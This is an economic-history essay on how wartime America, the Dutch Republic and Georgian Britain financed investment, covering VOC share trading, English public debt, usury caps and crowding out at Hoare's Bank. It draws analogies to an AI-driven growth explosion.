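Wars provide the best evidence of how quickly a country can redirect its output. American military spending rose from less than 2% of GDP in 1940 to around 40% in 1943 and 1944. The government raised taxes, sold war bonds, rationed consumer goods and told manufacturers what they could make. With little to buy, households saved about a quarter of their after-tax income. Output grew 17% to 19% a year from 1941 to 1943, the closest a large economy has come to explosive growth for several years in a row.

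The American war economy is a poor model for an AI takeoff for two reasons. Millions of Americans were still unemployed in 1940, so much of the growth came from putting idle people and factories to work, and it could not continue once they were busy. Most of the spending also went on weapons and soldiers, which do not add to later output. Private investment fell to about 3% of GDP in 1943, although the government paid for many new factories. Britain's peacetime investors took seventy years to move a twentieth of output to a new purpose, but the war shows that a rich country can move two-fifths within about four years if its government controls prices and materials and the public accepts the sacrifice.

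### Too little saving or too few projects

Britain's low investment rates could mean that savings were scarce or that few projects looked worthwhile. Williamson (1984), in *Why Was British Growth So Slow During the Industrial Revolution?*, blames scarce savings, which he attributes to government borrowing rather than a lack of thrift. He argues that huge borrowing for the French wars, which ended in 1815, crowded out private investment by absorbing money that would otherwise have paid for it. His calculation assumes that every pound the government borrowed would otherwise have gone into capital at home.

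The investment series give his argument only weak support. If war debt had held investment down, investment should have recovered after 1815. In Broadberry and de Pleijt's figures, it fell during the wars and fell further in the 1820s. In Crafts's figures, it rose throughout the wars, though it might have risen faster without them. Brezis (1995) also objects that this debate tends to ignore money from abroad, which could pay for British investment even when domestic saving was low.

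By Rodrik's test, low interest rates alongside low investment suggest a shortage of projects. Returns on land and similar safe assets fell from about 10% in 1300 to 5% after the Black Death and 4% by the mid-eighteenth century, yet fixed investment stayed below about 4% of GDP throughout this period. This evidence is incomplete because English law capped interest rates and lenders may have rationed credit.

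The evidence is clearer for the mid-nineteenth century. Britain's total investment reached almost 14% of GDP in the 1860s, but only about 10% of GDP went into capital at home. Savers sent the rest abroad, and overseas assets grew from 3% of national wealth in 1750 to 14% in 1870. Since Britain was exporting about a quarter of its savings, it did not lack savings in total, although particular firms may still have struggled to borrow. The United States, which had far more land to settle and connect, already had a fairly high investment rate in the mid-1830s, when Britain's was still low.

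A shortage of projects therefore seems the better explanation for Britain by the 1860s, but the question remains open for the eighteenth century. In an AI growth explosion, very profitable projects would be abundant, because explosive growth presupposes them. Lewis's process would also run faster if capital earned far more than it did in Victorian Britain, since high profits would soon pay for further investment. But the first round of building would still depend on existing savings, because owners would not yet have those profits to reinvest.

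## The Dutch financial revolution in company and market records

When Dutch merchants began sending fleets to Asia in the 1590s, they had to pay for ships, crews and silver long before any pepper arrived. At the same time, the Dutch Republic, a new state fighting for independence from Spain, needed money for its army. Half a century later, its merchants and its richest province, Holland, could borrow at some of the lowest interest rates in Europe.

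### Annuities sold by Holland's towns and province

Holland's towns had sold annuities since the Middle Ages. The buyer paid a lump sum and received a fixed payment every year. A redeemable annuity ran until the town chose to return the lump sum, and the buyer could never demand it back. A life annuity paid more a year but ended when a named person died.

*Public Finance and Economic Growth* (Gelderblom and Jonker 2011) describes how the province built its own borrowing on this habit. In 1482 the six largest towns jointly raised a loan on the province's behalf. Later, local tax receivers sold the province's annuities and paid the interest out of the taxes they collected. Lenders knew these officials personally, and the towns held the votes in the provincial assembly, so lenders had some influence over how the province spent their money.

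Even so, trust took decades to build. In the 1540s only Amsterdam had willing buyers, and wealthy citizens elsewhere were forced to buy. In the 1550s the province no longer needed to force anyone to buy, but it stopped paying interest in 1572, during the revolt against Spain. In 1590 it was paying 12% on new loans. As the Spanish army retreated and tax revenue grew, the rate fell to 8.3% in 1597 and 6.25% in 1608.

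The province also sold bills, which were loans of up to a year. The holder could pass a bill to someone else without formalities, or ask for the money back at the end of the term. This suited merchants, who could not predict when they would need cash. Few holders asked for repayment, because they knew they could get it. In 1621 they cashed in only 56,000 guilders' worth, when a skilled craftsman earned perhaps 300 guilders a year. The province thus built a permanent debt out of short loans. By 1648 it owed 125.5 million guilders, about 60% of it in bills.

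It had more trouble borrowing around 1600, when trade was booming. Between 1599 and 1603 it raised 6.5 million guilders, about half of it through forced loans on every household worth 2,000 guilders or more. Savers had the money, but they could earn much more from trade in Europe and the first voyages to Asia. An AI boom with many profitable projects could likewise make it harder for governments to borrow.

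### From single voyages to permanent capital

From 1594, merchants in several towns formed partnerships to trade with Asia, each for a single expedition. The directors collected money from people they knew and fitted out the ships. When the ships came back, the partners sold the cargo, divided the proceeds and closed the business. Investors could then put their money into the next voyage. Since they never had to wait more than a few years, they had little need to resell their stakes. But a partnership that lasted one voyage was a poor way to pay for forts, warships and trading posts that would be used for many voyages.

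In March 1602 the Republic's central assembly, the States General, combined the partnerships into the Dutch East India Company (Verenigde Oost-Indische Compagnie, or VOC) and gave it a 21-year monopoly on Dutch trade with Asia. Any inhabitant could subscribe between April and August, at offices in six towns, and the company raised 6.43 million guilders. Petram (2011), in *The world's first stock exchange*, counts 1,143 subscribers in Amsterdam. They promised 3.68 million guilders, an average of about 3,200 each, and paid it in instalments until 1606. Isaac le Maire, one of the founding directors, put in 85,000 guilders.

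The charter provided for a liquidation after ten years, when investors could withdraw their money. The directors did not liquidate the company in 1612, or in 1623 when the States General renewed the charter, and the original capital stayed in the company for almost two centuries. By contrast, the English East India Company, founded in 1600, raised new money for each group of voyages and had no permanent capital until 1657.

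Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, find that the VOC's form owed more to piecemeal repairs than to deliberate design. For example, the directors gained protection from personal liability only after the company had spent years trying out ways to deal with its shortages of money. Gelderblom and colleagues conclude that the legal form followed the company's economic needs. If so, the VOC is a weak example of a new institution setting off growth, because a profitable trade already existed and the institution adapted to it.

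The investors had very little say in how the company used their money. The company published no accounts during its first charter. Directors earned a percentage of the cost of fitting out ships, which rewarded them for sending too many. In 1622 shareholders complained about this in a series of pamphlets and also accused directors of manipulating the share price. The States General abolished the commission on fitting out ships and created committees of large shareholders with the right to inspect the books. But the committee members came from the same circle as the directors. They did not inspect the books again until 1647, and they could not tell ordinary shareholders what they learned.

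When the States General founded the Dutch West India Company in the early 1620s, with a charter much like the VOC's, many investors refused to subscribe because the VOC had treated its shareholders badly. The VOC did not need new investors, since it already had its capital and never issued new shares.

### A resale market for locked-in shares

VOC investors put up with this partly because they could sell their shares. A share was an entry under the owner's name in the company's books, and the VOC issued no certificates. To transfer one, buyer and seller went to the company's offices, the East India House. Two directors checked that the seller owned the amount being sold, and a bookkeeper then moved it from one account to the other. Fees and stamp tax came to 2.80 guilders, less than 0.1% of a share with a face value of 3,000 guilders.

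Trading began almost as soon as the subscription closed. Transfers peaked in the spring of 1603 and in December 1604 and 1605, when instalments fell due, so some subscribers were probably selling because they could not pay. The market helped the company collect its capital by replacing them with buyers who had cash. It also made the cancelled liquidation matter much less to shareholders, since they could sell their shares instead. In 1612 and 1613 shares traded at around 270% of face value, so somebody who had put in 3,000 guilders could sell for about 8,000.

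Small or odd amounts were harder to sell, because most traders wanted shares of exactly 3,000 guilders. Petram identifies two brothers, Christoffel and Jan Raphoen, who from the late 1620s made a business of buying small holdings, often from people who seldom traded, and selling standard shares to established merchants. In 1641 they bought shares with a face value of about 84,000 guilders and sold 79,000, although they usually held only 3,000 to 4,000. They were among the first market makers, dealers who stand ready to buy or sell at any time and earn the difference between the two prices.

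A buyer also needed to know that nobody could take the share back. In 1610 Allert van Balck sold a share to Hans Bouwer, who sold a similar one to Jan Hendricksz. Rotgans the next day. Rotgans asked to receive the share directly from Van Balck, who agreed. Bouwer then fled his creditors before Van Balck had received the full price. Van Balck sued to recover the share and lost in three courts, the last in 1622. The judges held that the share belonged to Rotgans because the company's books listed it under his name. Van Balck had a good claim to be the victim of a fraud, but the ruling meant that later buyers did not have to investigate a share's history.

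Petram argues that such judgments drew new groups into the market, including smaller merchants and Portuguese Jews. Transfers in Amsterdam roughly doubled, from 365 in 1609 to 713 in 1639. But the share price was also rising steeply in the 1630s, partly because the VOC paid dividends more often, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase in transfers came from better law. Petram also takes the growth in trading as proof that shareholders had accepted their limited rights, but it could just as well mean that selling was their only remedy.

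### Borrowing against a share

The resale market let shareholders borrow against shares they didn't want to sell. Shares were excellent collateral because a lender could quickly sell them if the borrower failed to pay. Traders often arranged these loans as what is now called a repurchase agreement, or repo, in which the borrower transferred shares to the lender for cash and promised to buy them back later at a slightly higher price. According to the *Glossary* to Petram's history of the market, lenders seldom advanced the full market value. They held back a margin, called a haircut, in case the price fell.

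Suppose a share with a face value of 3,000 guilders trades at 200%, and so is worth 6,000. A lender who applies a 20% haircut to the share's market value lends 4,800 guilders against it at 4% interest. A merchant who already owns the share can spend the 4,800 on grain or timber, sell the goods, and get the share back after a year for 4,992 guilders. During that year, the merchant's money finances a fleet in Asia and the lender's finances a cargo in the Baltic. The loan creates no new savings, but the collateral lets the merchant borrow from someone who might otherwise have refused.

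A speculator can use the same loan to buy the share, putting up only 1,200 guilders. If the share rises by 10%, it is worth 6,600 guilders. After repaying 4,992, the speculator has 1,608, a gain of 34% before any dividend. If the share falls by 10%, only 408 guilders remain after repayment, a loss of 66%. The share's value covers the 4,992 guilders owed to the lender unless it falls by more than about 17%.

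Dutch banks played little part in such lending. Amsterdam founded its Exchange Bank in 1609, and merchants who deposited coin there could pay each other by transfer between accounts. Share traders often settled their purchases this way, which saved them from handling coins of uncertain quality. But the bank lent very little, apart from advances to the VOC and the city. Rich merchants lent their own money instead. One such merchant's ledgers record 67 loans against VOC shares between 1673 and 1683.

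### Forward contracts and reputation

Many traders dealt in shares without visiting the East India House. In a forward contract, a buyer and a seller agreed on a price for a share that would change hands later. Amsterdam's grain traders had used such contracts since the mid-sixteenth century. In the first five months of 1607, one notary registered 25 for VOC shares. Traders soon avoided the notary's fee by writing two copies of the contract on one sheet and cutting it apart through a row of decorated letters. A mismatch between the halves at settlement showed that someone had cheated. By 1614 the provincial court had enforced several of these private contracts.

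Forwards also let people sell shares they did not own, hoping to buy them for less before delivery. In 1609 Isaac le Maire, who had quarrelled with his fellow directors and left the board, led a group that sold far more shares than it owned. According to the VOC's directors, the group then spread bad rumors about the company. The price recovered too soon, and the group lost about 45,000 guilders. At the directors' request, the States General banned such sales in 1610.

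Traders kept making these forward contracts even though they knew no court would uphold them. A forward required no payment in advance, so the losing party had a strong reason to default. Petram finds that traders protected themselves by dealing only with people whose reputation they knew. From about the 1660s they met in clubs, where someone who broke an agreement could expect to lose the other members' business. Jacob Athias and Manuel Levy Duarte, two jewelers who belonged to such clubs, turned over between 200,000 and 2 million guilders of shares a month in 1683 and 1684, but their holdings in the company's books never exceeded 3,000 guilders at face value in those years.

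The surviving evidence on this trade is lopsided. Court cases and notaries' papers mostly describe deals that went wrong. The VOC's ledgers omit forwards that traders settled in cash, and record only one transfer when a share had been resold several times. But the private ledgers confirm that a large market worked for decades partly outside the law. This market depended on a fairly small group of people who expected to keep trading with each other, a condition that would be hard to reproduce among strangers.

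### Whether shares or public debt came first

Historians long assumed that financial revolutions began with public debt. In Peter Dickson's 1967 account of England, the government replaced expensive short-term loans with secure long-term debt, investors learned to trade that debt, and private finance developed from this market.

Gelderblom and Jonker (2004), in *Completing a Financial Revolution*, reverse the order for Amsterdam, with the share market shaping public borrowing. Their sources include the VOC's record of share transfers from 1602 to 1611 and the accounts of the merchant Hans Thijs. They argue that shares attracted investors because they offered a chance of large gains and were easy to turn into cash. The share market led to a range of credit techniques, and by 1609 it was strong enough for investors to dictate the terms of new public loans.

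Their account of the order of events is convincing. In 16 of the years between 1613 and 1650, the town secretaries of Gouda recorded no sales of provincial annuities. The province charged 3.3% for a transfer, and holders of its bills could get cash from the tax receivers instead. A proper resale market for public debt appeared only after 1672, when France invaded and frightened holders rushed to sell, about 70 years after the first trades in VOC shares.

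It is less clear that shares had completed the capital market by 1609. The earliest repo Petram is certain of dates from 1618. Gelderblom and Jonker believe that Thijs's accounts contain earlier ones, but Petram doubts it. According to Petram, the market became modern only between 1630 and 1650.

Shares also cannot explain most of the fall in interest rates. Almost two-thirds of the province's drop from 12% to 6.25% happened before 1598, when the VOC did not yet exist. The rest coincided with rising tax revenue and fast-growing merchant fortunes. Gelderblom and Jonker themselves later attributed the fall mainly to savings. They estimate that the wealth of Amsterdam's merchants may have grown by as much as 12.5% a year between 1590 and 1609. This resembles the process Lewis described, in which high profits pay for the next round of investment.

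The share market was also small compared with the public debt. The VOC's capital stayed at 6.43 million guilders, while the province's debt grew from 14.4 million in 1609 to 125.5 million in 1648. Once subscribers had paid their last instalment, trading in VOC shares brought the company no new capital. The trading helped indirectly, by letting people safely commit money for decades and borrow against their shares for other purposes.

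### Cheap capital without an industrial revolution

Holland had cheap capital long before it industrialized, so cheap capital alone was not enough to start a takeoff. From 1655 the province paid 4% on its debt. By 1660 leading Amsterdam merchants were borrowing at 3% to 3.5%, and in 1683 the lowest rate on a loan against VOC shares was 2.5%. Dutch interest rates remained among the lowest in Europe for most of the eighteenth century. But steam-powered factories spread first in Britain and then in Belgium, and the Netherlands built them in large numbers only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

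Gelderblom and Jonker's explanation of the low rates makes this less surprising. Between 1621 and 1648, Holland borrowed roughly as much as it paid out in interest, so its creditors could finance the whole increase in its debt by lending their interest back. After the peace, the province stopped borrowing, just as Dutch economic growth was slowing. It still paid its creditors 6 to 7 million guilders a year, and rates fell because they struggled to find places to invest the money. Cheap capital was therefore largely a result of a weakening economy. In Rodrik's terms, Holland after 1650 looks short of investment projects rather than funds, like El Salvador in the 1990s.

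Much of the surplus went abroad. From the late 1650s foreign rulers sought Dutch loans, with Denmark among the first. In the eighteenth century Amsterdam lent to the governments of Denmark, Austria and Russia, and Dutch investors also bought English public debt. Like Britain in the 1860s, the Republic had no overall shortage of savings.

Dutch manufacturers may still have lacked credit. The low rates in the records are those paid by the province, the VOC, famous merchants and people with shares to pledge, not by unknown inventors with plans for a spinning machine. The law also capped interest, and in 1655 the authorities lowered the limit to 4%. Traders ignored the cap in share dealings, but a cautious lender who obeyed it could not charge more for a risky factory loan and so had no reason to make one. Such credit rationing would leave low interest rates in the records. However, early factories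 did not need much capital, and even in Britain they received only a small share of investment.

The main rival explanations concern the profitability of factories. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain mechanized first because its labor was expensive and its coal was cheap, so machines that burned coal to save labor were profitable there. Dutch wages were high too, but the country relied on peat, wind and imported coal. Joel Mokyr, who compared the Netherlands with Belgium after 1795, thought high wages were the obstacle because they left Dutch manufacturers with small profits to reinvest, while Belgian manufacturers could hire cheaply and expand. Other historians blame the heavy taxes that serviced the public debt, the tariffs of larger neighbors, or the small home market.

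Allen and Mokyr disagree about the effect of high wages, and their explanations imply different roles for finance. If Allen is right, better access to credit would have changed little, because Dutch factories would have lost money. Mokyr's explanation requires that manufacturers had to rely on their own profits even though nearby savers were lending to foreign kings at low rates. In that case the Dutch financial problem was one of intermediation, which more saving or lower interest rates would not have solved. The share and debt records cannot settle the disagreement because manufacturers rarely appear in them. Allen's account has the advantage of explaining why savers sent so much money abroad, since Dutch factories gave them little reason to keep it at home.

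## The English financial revolution in interest rates and bank ledgers

England's financial revolution came almost a century after Holland's. In 1688, when Holland could borrow for the long term at 4%, the English king could raise only small, short loans at 6% to 30%. That year, in the Glorious Revolution, Parliament's leaders helped the Dutch prince William of Orange replace James II, and William soon took England into a long war with France. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to £47 million by 1740, when it was paying 3% on new loans.

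### Debt backed by Parliament's taxes

North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, attribute the change to politics. Earlier kings had been bad debtors. In 1617 James I raised nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but did not repay the principal, and he made the lenders renew the loan every year, mostly without interest. His son Charles I cut the rate to 8%, and the lenders waited until 1628 for their money. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

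After 1688 the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or to change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against him. Parliament represented the wealthy people who lent to the government, so lenders had a say in whether the government kept its promises.

From the early 1690s, Parliament voted a specific tax to pay the interest on each new long-term loan. In 1694, after the war had used up the first of these loans, the government invited the subscribers to the next one to form a bank. The subscription filled in less than two weeks. The subscribers lent £1.2 million at 8% and received a charter for the Bank of England. The Bank handled the government's loan accounts and could lend to the king only with Parliament's approval. If the government had stopped paying interest, it would have ruined the bank it needed for its next loan. In 1698, Parliament added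 a fund to cover the interest whenever a tax brought in too little.

North and Weingast list the main long-term loans, including these:

| Date | Amount | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 1693 | £0.7 million | 14% |
| March 1694 | £1.0 million | 14% |
| March 1694 (Bank of England) | £1.2 million | 8% |
| July 1698 | £2.0 million | 8% |
| March 1707 | £1.2 million | 6.25% |
| July 1721 | £0.5 million | 5% |
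| March 1728 | £1.8 million | 4% |
| May 1731 | £0.8 million | 3% |

The drop from 14% to 8% within one month in 1694 came mostly from the terms of the loans. The 14% loans were life annuities or annuities that ended after 16 years, so each payment included some of the principal. A payment of 14% for 16 years is equivalent to an interest rate of less than 12%. The Bank's subscribers also accepted a lower rate because they were getting a banking business. Comparable rates therefore fell from 8% in the 1690s to 3% in 1731, mostly after the wars with France ended in 1713.

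*Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (Sussman and Yafeh, 2006) finds that the British government's borrowing costs stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, partly because of war and political instability. British rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain borrowed no more cheaply than European countries with weaker protection of property. Their earlier paper, *Constitutions and Commitment*, reports that the extra interest lenders demanded for risk rose after the revolution. Sussman and Yafeh conclude that investors do not reward institutional reforms in the short run.

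But borrowing costs alone understate the change. Between 1688 and 1697 the debt grew from about £1 million to nearly £17 million, or roughly 40% of a year's output. A government that borrows that much more would normally pay a much higher rate or find no lenders. The reforms seem to have let the government borrow far more right away, but at low rates only a generation later.

Lenders also had to consider who controlled Parliament. *Credible Commitment* argues that giving several bodies a veto does not by itself make a government's promises credible, because one party may control all of them. When the Tories, who were less friendly to the Bank of England, won the election of 1710, the Bank's share price fell and stayed low for nearly four years (McColloch 2013, *A Shackled Revolution?*).

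### Whether private credit became cheaper

North and Weingast think the revolution helped private borrowers as much as it helped the government. Courts and a Parliament that could stop the king from cheating his lenders could also stop him from seizing a merchant's goods. Government bonds gave savers an asset they could easily sell, and banks could hold these bonds and use deposits to make private loans. As interest rates fell, more private projects became worth undertaking.

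Much of their evidence concerns the growth of financial business. The volume of short-dated securities in London rose from £300,000 a year in the early 1690s to £11 million in the early 1710s. London had about 25 banks in the 1720s and 70 by 1800. The Bank of England had £2.9 million of notes in circulation by 1720, and it had begun lending to merchants. They also say private interest rates roughly followed public ones, but concede that the data on private rates are sketchy before 1750 and almost nonexistent before 1688.

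Later researchers filled some of that gap and found no break in 1688. Stephen Quinn found no effect of the revolution on the rates that Child's Bank in London charged for loans between 1680 and 1705. Gregory Clark used the records of charities, which invested in land and rent charges. An investor in a rent charge paid a lump sum for a fixed yearly payment from an estate. If a charge of £5 a year cost £100, the buyer earned 5%. Clark found that returns on land and rent charges declined between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, and that neither the civil war of the 1640s nor the Glorious Revolution disturbed the trend. Sussman, in *Financial Developments in London*, adds that the cost of capital there was already falling during the seventeenth century.

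Clark's series is the most useful of these because the law limited the interest on private loans but not the return on rent charges. Quinn's loan rates are therefore a much weaker guide to the supply of credit.

### Lending under a legal ceiling

English usury laws capped interest rates at 6% until 1714 and 5% afterwards. A lender who charged more risked a fine of three times the sum lent. Government securities were exempt.

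Suppose that London's bankers have £100,000 to lend and the law forbids them to charge more than 5%. Borrowers want £150,000 at that rate, and without the law the market would settle at 7%. The bankers lend their £100,000 at 5% and turn the other applicants away. Depositors then withdraw £20,000 to buy government bonds, so the bankers can lend only £80,000. Credit is now scarcer, and some of the borrowers turned away would pay 8% or more. But the bankers' ledgers still show loans at 5%, so the shortage is visible only in the amount lent.

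Adam Smith approved of such a ceiling if it was set a little above the rate safe borrowers paid, because he thought that at 8% or 10% most of the money would go to spendthrifts and reckless promoters. Banks with the same worry might have turned applicants away even without a law, but then their rates would have had no particular reason to match the legal limit.

Temin and Voth, in *Private borrowing during the financial revolution*, looked for that coincidence in the ledgers of Hoare's Bank. Its founder, Richard Hoare, was a goldsmith who moved his business to London's Fleet Street in the 1690s and gradually turned it into a bank, which still operates there. The ledgers list 721 borrowers who took out 1,065 loans between 1695 and 1724.

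Almost all of the bank's interest-bearing loans were at the legal limit. When the law lowered that limit from 6% to 5%, the bank's typical rate fell by almost exactly one percentage point. Temin and Voth compared the rates on 487 loans with the rate the government was paying at the time and found no reliable connection.

This counts against North and Weingast's claim that the lower limit of 1714 was a sign that market rates had already fallen. If rates had fallen, Hoare's should have been making many loans below 6% before Parliament acted, but it made few. The limit mattered less in 1774, when government bonds yielded about 3.5%. The bank was then lending at 4%, 4.5% and 5%, so it could charge riskier clients more than safer ones.

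Hoare's chose its borrowers largely by acquaintance and collateral. Between 1705 and 1709, its 20 largest clients received 69% of the money it lent. In 1707 it lent £22,865 to Marcus Moses, a diamond dealer from Hamburg who still owed it £4,650, and it lent him another £6,780 in 1708. The partners' own capital was then £66,034, so his default would have cost them half of it. Birth had little influence on the terms, and the large borrowers included both commoners and dukes, but the bank still served a small circle of wealthy people.

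The lower limit narrowed the circle of borrowers. Good risks kept their access to credit, and the bank presumably refused weaker ones. In their book, Temin and Voth describe Hoare's clients becoming more aristocratic after 1714 and suspect that the bank had dropped merchants and manufacturers. McColloch offers another explanation, that West End banks preferred to serve the landed classes and looked down on commerce. Snobbery could explain why the bank had noble clients, but not why its clientele shifted after 1714. Grossman (2013), in a review of Temin and Voth's book, counts their analysis of the lower limit as a natural experiment among its strongest parts.

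### Hoare's Bank in wartime

Britain was at war for more than half of the years between 1692 and 1815. It paid for most of the fighting by borrowing, as Clark (1999) describes in *Government Debt, War, and Crowding Out*. Historians can use these wars to test whether public borrowing reduces private lending. *Government Spending, Interest Rates, Prices, and Budget Deficits in the United Kingdom* attributes most British deficits from the early 1700s to 1918 to temporary military spending, so the government was not borrowing in response to conditions in the loan market.

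During the Seven Years' War (1756–63), Hoare's told a client that it was not lending to anyone on any security, because the government was raising millions and the bank had to be ready when depositors withdrew money to buy the new bonds. Deposits paid no interest, while the bonds yielded 3% to 6%. The bank could cut its lending fairly quickly by refusing to renew loans, since half of them lasted less than 281 days.

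Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, used the bank's yearly balance sheets to check whether this was typical. Because lending grew from £50,000 in 1702 to more than £2 million in 1860, they compared each year's lending from 1720 onward with its long-run trend. Lending was below trend in 68% of war years and 37% of peacetime years. The bank kept 29.5% of its assets in cash during wars and 25.1% in peacetime.

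On average, lending was about 9% lower in wartime. Each extra percentage point of interest on government debt was associated with a roughly 15% drop in lending. When the debt rose 8% above its trend, lending fell by 3% in the first year and was down by 5.5% in the third.

The fall at Hoare's is well documented, but Hoare's is only one bank. Temin and Voth chose it because they knew of no comparable records from any other bank, and they acknowledge that a firm that survived for centuries may be unusual. It was also close to the market in government debt, where wartime withdrawals would have been heaviest. Its deposits moved somewhat in step with those at the Bank of England, but Temin and Voth could check this only from 1844. Grossman points out that the Industrial Revolution was centered more than 150 miles from Fleet Street, where Hoare's was located.

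### How much private investment the wars displaced

Williamson made the largest claim about crowding out. He calculated that without the French wars of 1793–1815, British income would have grown 1.5 percentage points a year faster, or about twice as fast as it did.

Carol Heim and Philip Mirowski replied in 1987 that interest rates did not fit Williamson's argument. If the government had been outbidding private investors for scarce savings, real interest rates (interest minus inflation) should have risen. Nominal rates were somewhat higher during the wars, but prices rose enough that real rates were lower. Williamson answered that lenders rightly expected prices to fall once peace came. A bond paying 5% loses purchasing power in a year when prices rise by 6%, but it is still a good investment if prices then fall for a decade. The dispute therefore depended on what lenders expected, which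 nobody recorded systematically.

Clark, in *Debt, Deficits, and Crowding Out*, reconstructed the returns on private assets from 1725 to 1839. Private returns rose little with either deficits or government debt, even though the market value of that debt was twice British GDP by the 1820s. This is a stronger objection than Heim and Mirowski's, because the usury laws did not hold down returns on rent charges and land. If the wars had left private borrowers desperate for money, savers should have demanded a better return on rent charges too. Temin and Voth's rationing theory cannot easily explain why they did not, unless charities and other buyers of land seldom considered lending to businesses.

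People may have saved more. Robert Barro argued that they put money aside because they knew taxes would have to service the debt, so government borrowing did not reduce private investment. Money also came from abroad, as the Dutch bought British bonds and other Europeans moved money to London for safety during the wars with revolutionary France.

Temin and Voth's own estimates are smaller than Williamson's. When government debt was 1% above trend, Hoare's lending was between 0.2% and 0.34% below trend. They compare this with Williamson's assumption that each pound of debt displaced a pound of private investment, but their estimates are in percentages, so the two can't be compared directly. Suppose the government owes £200 million and private borrowers owe the banks £50 million. A 1% rise in the debt is £2 million and a 0.3% fall in bank loans is £150,000, so each extra pound of debt displaces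 less than a tenth of a pound of bank lending. Mortgages and personal loans may have fallen as well, but the bank's books cannot show by how much.

They then ask whether less lending meant less production. This table shows how far industrial output was from its trend, on average, in four kinds of years between 1720 and 1862:

| | Hoare's lending above trend | Hoare's lending below trend |
|---|---|---|
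| Peacetime | 3.2% above | 3.3% above |
| Wartime | 3.7% above | 6% below |

Temin and Voth conclude that wars damaged industry when they also caused a credit shortage. But in peacetime, output was just as high when Hoare's was lending little. If scarce credit had been holding industry back, weak lending should have hurt it in peacetime too. Temin and Voth reply that only the changes in lending caused by government borrowing affected output, since the bank's private troubles did not reflect conditions elsewhere. The table also fits another possible explanation, that the most expensive wars disrupted trade and raised taxes so much that industry suffered whatever the banks did.

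McColloch doubts that savings limited private lending at all, mainly because of the Bank of England. Merchants paid each other with bills of exchange, promises to pay a fixed sum in a few months. The Bank supplied merchants with cash by discounting these bills, which meant buying them early for slightly less than their face value. It did not keep its notes in a fixed ratio to its gold, and it could expand its discounting in a crisis. Its discounting rose greatly in the early 1760s. McColloch connects the rise with the growth of industry and provincial banks, but those were also the last years of the Seven Years' War. So while Hoare's was calling in loans, the Bank was lending far more to trade.

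This weakens the case for generalizing from Hoare's, though McColloch overstates the point. The Bank itself rationed its discounts at the end of 1795, when the government was borrowing heavily. New banknotes could also keep trade moving, but they didn't create more workers or iron for private use. Bills came due within months, so they were little help to a builder who needed a loan for years. The historian T. S. Ashton thought builders suffered most in wartime, because they could no longer get loans once interest rates reached 5%.

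Crowding out therefore seems to have been real but much smaller than Williamson calculated. Temin and Voth think the debt may have done more good than harm in the long run. Savers might have used banks less if they had not been able to move their deposits into safe government bonds every few years.

### How early industry paid for itself

The owners of the early cotton mills and ironworks were socially and geographically distant from Hoare's Bank. They mostly paid for new equipment out of their profits and raised the rest from partners, relatives and acquaintances. James Watt developed his steam engine with money from the ironmaster John Roebuck. After Roebuck went bankrupt in 1773, the manufacturer Matthew Boulton took over his share and paid for the engine's further development.

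Banks outside London, known as country banks, numbered no more than a dozen in 1750, about 120 in 1784 and 370 in 1800. Owners of textile firms and foundries set up many of the banks in industrial districts. Banks in farming counties often had more deposits than they could lend to good local borrowers, so they sent money to London, and banks in industrial towns drew on London for funds. London bankers could thus help to finance mills whose owners they had never met, through local bankers who knew them. But the law limited a bank to six partners, which kept banks small, and they mostly made short-term loans for wages and raw materials.

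McColloch argues that this was enough, since early machinery was cheap and manufacturers mainly needed cash to cover the months before customers paid. Ventura and Voth, in *Debt into Growth*, think the new industries had far too little capital. They point out that manufacturing capital earned more than 10% a year, rising to about 25% as the Industrial Revolution progressed, while safe borrowers paid 5% or less. This gap overstates what outside lenders could have gained, because the profits partly rewarded owners for their own work and for the risk of ruin, and because the firms that left good records were often the successful ones. Lenders who could charge only 5% also had little reason to share the risk, however profitable the mill.

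Lewis's model implied that profits limit the growth of an owner who has no outside money, and simple bookkeeping turns that limit into a formula. Profit is the profit rate times the capital, and the owner reinvests a share of it:

new capital = share reinvested × profit rate × existing capital

Dividing both sides by existing capital gives

growth of capital = profit rate × share reinvested

The profit rate here is net of the cost of replacing worn-out equipment. At a 20% profit rate, a mill worth £2,000 earns £400 a year. If the family that owns it lives on £100 and reinvests £300, its capital grows by 15% a year and doubles in five years.

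Loans relax this limit when the mill earns more than the interest. If the family also borrows £1,000 at 5%, its £3,000 of capital earns £600. After £50 of interest and £100 of living costs, it can reinvest £450, and its own capital grows by 22.5%. With loans, the formula becomes

growth of own capital = share reinvested × [profit rate + loan ratio × (profit rate − interest rate)]

where the loan ratio is the amount borrowed for each pound of the owner's money. For this mill the ratio is 0.5, and it has to borrow more every year to keep the ratio there. A loan for raw cotton helps in the same way as a loan for machinery, because it lets the owner put more of the family's money into machines. Early industry was thus less self-financed than a list of who paid for the machines would suggest.

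The formula also helps to show when self-financing held industry back. According to Ventura and Voth, cotton output rose 42-fold between 1780 and 1860, an average of just under 5% a year. If capital grew at the same rate, owners earning 10% had to reinvest about half of their profits, and those earning 25% only a fifth, so profits alone could have paid for the growth. In the 1780s, though, cotton output grew by more than 12% a year according to Crafts's estimates, which would have required unusually high profits or outside finance. Self-financing was therefore most likely to limit the new industries near the start, when they were growing fastest. Almost no firm relying on profits of the size Ventura and Voth report could grow by 30% a year.

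### Whether public debt sped industrialization

Ventura and Voth argue that if private finance was too weak for nobles to lend to mill owners, government borrowing from nobles took nothing from industry and may even have helped it. Without government bonds, nobles would have spent their savings on draining, fencing and improving land, which employed workers but earned little. When they bought bonds instead, farming needed fewer workers, so wages fell throughout the economy. Lower wages raised the profits of mill owners, who reinvested them. Voth also co-authored the best evidence that government debt reduced private lending.

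Their account requires bonds to pay more than land and less than factories, and the available returns follow that order. They cite Clark's estimate that enclosure, the conversion of shared fields into private farms, earned an average of 0.6% a year after costs between 1600 and 1830. The Duke of Northumberland invested nearly £1 million in his estates from 1847 to 1878 and earned a return of 2.5%, when government bonds paid more than 3%. Some nobles understood early that bonds paid better than land. The Earl of Shelburne held 99% of his wealth in government debt when he died in 1751.

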